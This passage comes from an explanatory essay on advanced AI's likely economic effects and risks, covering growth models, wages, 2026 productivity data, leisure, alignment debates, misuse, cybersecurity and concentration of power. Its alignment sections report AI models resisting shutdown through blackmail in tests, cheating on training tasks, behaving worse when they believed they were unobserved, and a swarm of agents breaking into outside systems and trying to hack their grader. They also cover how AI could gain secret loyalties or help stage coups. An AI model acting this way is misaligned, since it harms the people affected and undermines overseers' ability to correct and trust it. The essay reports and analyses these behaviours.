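A small error in the lower estimate could therefore change the long-run answer completely. The inputs are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks machines had taken over, and they call this their "heroic measurement". On their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. They describe the paper as preliminary and say its numbers may change.

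Both futures are also based on past rates of automation, so neither represents a world where advanced AI arrives within a few years and is used to advance robotics. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario Jones presented, mainly because the blogger expects automation sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The models can't settle this because their builders choose the speed of automation. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

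### What this could do to wages

Higher output does not necessarily mean higher wages. In Kording and Marinescu's model, people whom AI replaces in mental work move into physical jobs. Abundant intelligence makes physical workers more productive, which raises their pay, but the influx of workers lowers it. With a fixed stock of AI, wages first rise and then fall as automation spreads. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages keep rising until they level off.

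Kording and Marinescu suggest investing in physical capital, such as buildings and equipment, so the newcomers have something to work with. That would help as long as physical work requires people. If robots could do that work too, for less than it costs a person to live, most people would have to rely on assets they owned or the state for income, so it would matter who owned the machines.

### What the figures for 2026 measure

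American output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, published in November. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised the figure to 2.4 per cent. The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent, so neither figure is unusual. Hourly pay rose by only 0.7 per cent after inflation over the same year.

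Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects causes older than generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent boom largely disappears after adjusting for how hard firms were using their existing workers and equipment.

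Building data centres has had a surprisingly small effect too. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the construction boom has raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the rise in share prices that came with it. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of that went on imports, which add to the output of the countries that make the chips. Furman warns that this is only one model, and says elsewhere that the model tends to show small responses.

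This estimate covers the effect of spending on data centres and their chips. By design, it excludes any economic gains from the work those chips go on to do.

The productivity figures measure only the effect of AI that most firms barely use and that can't yet run a factory or care for a patient. People who expect full automation to cause explosive growth and those who expect weak links to prevent it would both predict fairly ordinary growth in 2026. The figures therefore provide very little evidence about what would happen if AI later became able to do nearly all work. They do count against Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, in which income is already growing at more than 4 per cent a year.

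### How fast institutions can change

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have doubts about how well AI can forecast, but they expect it to transform society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani argue that the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They criticise both people who assume superintelligence would remove every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. They agree that clinical trials will delay new drugs, but want to ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe.

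Electric power is a good precedent for their view. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, often by putting one large motor where the steam engine had been. These motors worked well, but the big gains came in the 1920s, after managers had learned to arrange factories around them and owners had built new single-storey factories in which each machine had its own small motor.

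AI might shorten that kind of delay by planning the new factory and training the staff. New firms could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older firms that have not yet adapted. This should work well in software and online services, but less well in hospitals, housebuilding and electricity supply, where a newcomer needs licences, land or access to somebody else's network.

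This problem especially affects Amodei's hope for poor countries. Half of his 20 per cent growth would come from better decisions, but many governments already receive sound economic advice and don't follow it, because powerful people profit from the current arrangements. AI could make the advice better and cheaper, though ministers would still have to act on it.

### What growth leaves out

GDP can also miss real improvements. RAND points out that search engines, social media and chatbots cost users nothing, so official figures largely leave out their value. Statisticians find it hard to judge how much better a new phone is than an old one. A cheap pill that prevented heart disease might at first reduce measured output by ending the need for expensive surgery. Conversable Economist suggests that extra decades of healthy life could matter more to people than anything AI does for growth.

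Some things stay scarce no matter how much an economy produces. Suppose ten families want to live beside a lake with room for five houses. If all their incomes rise tenfold, they can all bid ten times as much, but five families must still live elsewhere. Better transport and taller buildings would make more places pleasant to live in, but not everyone could live on the same shore.

Status is scarce by definition, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of anything. The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods in 1976 and argued that people would compete harder for them as they grew richer. Human attention is also limited, because a person is awake for only about sixteen hours a day and people cannot, on average, receive more undivided attention from each other than they give. AI companions can listen for as long as anyone likes. That will satisfy some people,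 but not those who want a particular friend to listen.

These limits matter much less to the poor, so the case for rapid growth is much stronger in a poor country such as Malawi than in a rich one such as Monaco. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Most of what they lack is food, medicine, clean water and electricity, and industry can make more of all of these.

### When nothing needs doing

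In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and work about fifteen hours a week. He was roughly right about income, but most full-time employees still work more than twice as long as he expected. Higher incomes let people work less than they did in 1930, but people used much of the gain to buy more goods and services.

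Bostrom considers a more extreme case in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. He imagines a world at technological maturity that has also solved its political problems, and asks what people would do there. He calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. This is the easier part, because children, retired people and aristocrats have often lived well without paid work. Deep redundancy would also remove the practical reasons for most of what people do in their free time. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug gave the same health and strength, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their brain. A robot might look after a child better than the parents could.

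Bostrom replies that people could still enjoy themselves, and he thinks philosophers too easily dismiss the value of sheer pleasure. He adds that people could set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to move a ball with a club even though carrying it would be easier. As some evidence that this works, Jones notes that chess is more popular than ever, even though a phone can now beat Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player.

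Games may not satisfy someone who wants their efforts to make a real difference, but some purposes require a particular person, however capable the machines are. A woman who promised her father she would finish his memoir can't keep her promise by having an AI finish it, and a child may want her own parents at the school play. Bostrom thinks traditions, promises and relationships could still give people real reasons to act, though perhaps fewer than they have now.

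## Whether humanity would hold the power

Nearly everyone who says advanced AI would give humanity these powers assumes that people would direct it. That assumption could fail even if the engineering succeeds. The AI might pursue something other than what people want. It might obey anyone who asks, including people who want to do great harm. Or a small group might control it and use it to rule everyone else. Nobody can put a reliable probability on any of these outcomes, and some protections against one make another more likely.

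### Why optimists assume aligned AI

Researchers call an AI aligned if it reliably tries to do what people intend, and misaligned if it doesn't. Amodei assumed alignment in *Machines of Loving Grace* because he wanted to describe a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. That was a reasonable way to ask what AI could do, but it means his forecasts of cures and growth are not evidence that the AI will be aligned.

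Amodei argues for the assumption in *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, where he rejects two opposite views. One is that AI can't become dangerous because developers train it to follow instructions. Anthropic's own experiments count against this. When researchers told its model Claude that they would shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible. In another experiment, they told Claude not to cheat on training tasks where cheating was possible, but it cheated anyway and then began behaving destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it helped them find faults in the tasks.

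The opposite view is that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. Computing power, money and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so an AI trained on thousands of tasks may learn to seek them everywhere. Amodei replies that this argument assumes an AI with one narrow goal. He says that real models learn a wide range of human-like characters from their training text, and that developers can train them towards a good one. He considers misalignment a real risk, but doesn't think it is inevitable, or even probable, "from first principles".

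In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### The same engineering with the opposite conclusion

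Yudkowsky and Soares accept almost all of the engineering claim. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a story in which a superintelligence develops molecular machines, boils the oceans to cool its equipment and takes stars apart for fuel. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, part of the book's online supplement, they call each of these technologies speculative. They are more confident that whatever a superintelligence built would come close to the limits of physics. But they expect the superintelligence to use this power for its own ends, and everyone to die as a result.

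Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, not by writing goals into it. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who ate energy-rich food and had children. People came to enjoy sweetness and sex, and then invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. They argue that a superintelligence might likewise depart from what its developers wanted once it had options it never had in training. Whatever it wanted, more energy and matter would help, and people would be in the way. Its developers might get only one chance to get its goals right, because they couldn't correct an AI that had already overpowered them.

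The comparison with evolution is a good reason to doubt that well-behaved models must have good goals. It is weaker support for near-certain disaster, because evolution had no way to inspect a brain or respond to a problem, and AI developers can do some of both. But a critic discussing *On the Adolescence of Technology* on the forum LessWrong says that what Amodei calls a hidden assumption is "a carefully argued conclusion". An AI with complicated motives might still pursue them ruthlessly. Both sides need to know whether the character an AI developed under human correction would last once people could no longer correct it, and no experiment on today's models can settle that.

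Constant correction can keep an unstable aircraft flying, but a sufficiently capable AI could hide its errors or resist correction. Detecting errors is already difficult. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's inner workings so that it acted as if it were not being tested, it behaved worse.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic's models

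In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its present models are safe enough. It says that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all their behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It admits that the models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

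Three researchers at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

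This gives little reassurance about advanced AI, which by definition would not have limited abilities. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

More testing would help only up to a point. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a serious failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in a thousand tasks. A million copies doing ten tasks each a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether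 AI might try to escape human control.

An incident in July 2026 changed Amodei's mind about how fast AI should improve. Without being asked, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the program grading their work. They did little damage, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) Amodei warned that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have been catastrophic. He proposed making AI improve more slowly and thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. That would probably delay some of the cures he promises, but he thinks the delay is worth it.

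### Knowledge that can also destroy

Suppose instead that AI does exactly what its users ask. The scientist Michael Nielsen points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that deeper understanding gives people more power to improve the world and to damage it. Deutsch's argument applies as much to weapons nobody has thought of yet as to cures.

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this is partly luck. Nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to obtain, but physicists could not have been sure of that before they understood how such weapons work. If anyone could have made them at home,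 cities might not have survived.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from secretly doing what nearly everyone opposes, and countries can't reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate. Among billions of people, a few also want to cause destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom did not claim to know that a technology capable of such devastation is there to be discovered. If it is, advanced AI could lead humanity to it sooner by speeding up invention.

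AI could also make existing dangers available to more people. A simple formula shows the effect:

expected attackers = people with the ability × share of them who would use it

Suppose one person in ten million would try to kill as many people as possible. If 10,000 people have the ability, the expected number of attackers is 0.001, so there will probably never be one. If AI gives the ability to 100 million people, the expected number rises to ten. Amodei thinks the real increase could be larger, because people who spend years acquiring dangerous skills usually have careers and stable lives, so they are less likely than average to want to use those skills to kill.

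Amodei thinks the best objection is that people with violent impulses may lack the patience for a project lasting months, even with expert help. This may explain why some feared attacks have not happened. He considers their impatience flimsy protection, since a single exception could be enough.

AI companies can train models to refuse such requests and add filters to block dangerous answers. Amodei says Anthropic's filters against biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models, so a competitor could save money by leaving them out. Laws could require every company to use such filters. Bostrom considered much stronger measures, including constant monitoring of everyone, but recognised that a government could use this to oppress people.

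### When defence keeps up

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, the companies said they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding the methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

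The knowledge could help a thief or a spy, but here the people who found it also warned those who could respond. Optimists can fairly reply that better AI strengthens defence as well as attack. In 2019 the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that as both sides in a conflict invest more, the advantage may go first to attackers and later to defenders. Software gives a simple example. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share *p* of them. If defenders fix a share *r* of what they find before anyone can exploit it, then

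flaws attackers can use = 100 × *p* × (1 − *r* × *p*)

| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix everything they find | Usable flaws if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

Better AI first makes the program more dangerous and then much safer if defenders fix every weakness, but it keeps making the program more dangerous if they fix only half. Defenders therefore need more than AI as good as the attackers'. They must find the weakness early enough, a repair must exist, and the repair must reach the people who need it before attackers do. A head start helps with all of this, which is a strong argument for withholding the methods while organisations change their encryption.

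Cryptography mostly meets these conditions, because replacements already exist. But new encryption can't protect messages that somebody has already copied and kept to decrypt later. Amodei is less hopeful about biology. A contagious disease spreads by itself, while doctors have to detect it, make a vaccine and deliver it to millions of people. He supports research into early detection, cleaner air and faster vaccines, but for now he expects prevention to matter more.

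Withholding the methods also has a cost. It leaves two companies, and perhaps a government, with an ability that nobody else has.

### A few people in control

An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would be aligned in one sense, but it would also obey a dictator who owned it. Amodei points out that repressive governments have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to carry out the worst orders. A ruler with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would need far fewer of them. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies that lead in AI, then about undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then about AI companies, including his own.

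The danger extends to democracies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes several ways a small group could seize power in one. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal only to that leader. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into models that the army later buys. A company could also keep its best models to itself and use them to plan a takeover.

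Faster growth makes a lead more valuable. Suppose two countries can both build self-expanding industry, but one starts a year earlier. The leader would have twice as much industry as its rival if industry doubles every year, and 4,096 times as much if it doubles every month. A rival with nuclear weapons might still be able to protect itself, though Amodei isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would work against a country with far better AI.

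A few people could also gain control without force. Amodei argues that democracy depends partly on governments and employers needing ordinary people's work. If machines did that work, people would lose the power to strike, and governments could depend on a few companies for most of their tax revenue. He notes that the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller owned the equivalent of about 2 per cent of American GDP. The same share would now be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei can imagine AI creating personal fortunes of several trillion dollars.

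### Agreements before anyone has won

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that solving alignment would not guarantee a good outcome. In its thought experiment, the past century's changes happen in a decade, while people think and hold meetings at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. AI advisers could help, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

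Forethought therefore wants governments to agree on how to share power before advanced AI arrives. While several countries and companies still think they could lose the race, each has a reason to accept limits on the winner, but once one has won, it has much less reason to agree. Forethought suggests spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many organisations. This would make it harder for one group to dominate, but it could also give more people dangerous abilities, and it would leave most countries with little control of their own.

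Amodei wants democracies to keep advanced chips from China so that democracies can build AI more carefully and still stay ahead. At home, he would ban AI propaganda and mass surveillance by governments and require much closer scrutiny of AI companies. To share the wealth from AI, he supports higher taxes on the rich and perhaps special taxes on AI companies. He and Anthropic's other founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Anthropic has also contributed 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

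Altman proposed more specifically, in *Moore's Law for Everything*, that large American companies pay 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for every adult citizen. A similar tax on land would add cash. Amodei imagines AI and related companies together being worth $30 trillion. A 2.5 per cent tax on that would raise $750 billion a year, or about $2,800 for each American adult. Divided among everyone on Earth, it would come to about $90 each a year, which is a month's income for someone living on $3 a day. A national fund could make Americans better off without giving anything to the world's poorest people. Even generous payments would give recipients little power if whoever controlled the AI could stop the payments.

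### Who gains from these promises

Critics point out that the people promising abundance are often selling AI. In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, James O'Sullivan (2025) argues that stories about superintelligence help AI companies justify enormous valuations and avoid democratic control. Investors who think a company is building humanity's last invention may see ordinary business measures as irrelevant. O'Sullivan mainly criticises warnings of doom and claims that superintelligence is inevitable, but his point about valuations applies at least as well to promises of cures and wealth.

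Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, makes a related criticism of Amodei's call to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to sell shares, and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks profit is not the main motive. In *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap* (2026), Torres responds to Amodei's promises, made around the time of Anthropic's investor presentation, that AI could end major diseases and bring "an age of miracles". Torres calls this a "marketing strategy" that hides a plan to replace humanity with "posthumans", people radically altered by technology. As evidence, Torres quotes a passage from *Machines of Loving Grace* about giving people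 full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction. But Amodei published that passage openly, and wanting to let people change their own bodies is different from wanting to replace humanity. Still, cures are easier to sell than such changes, and someone who wants cures may not want the changes too.

Amodei anticipated some of this criticism in the same 2024 essay, where he wrote that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits of their technology. He gave this as one reason he had mostly written about risks. His later promises to investors are the kind of talk he had warned about.

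None of this shows that the promises are false, since whether a drug works or Mars has enough nitrogen doesn't depend on who makes money from the answer. But if a chief executive would make the same promise whether or not it were true, the promise is no evidence either way. Anyone can check the calculation of how much oxygen Mars would need, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence about what AI companies' newest models can do. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.
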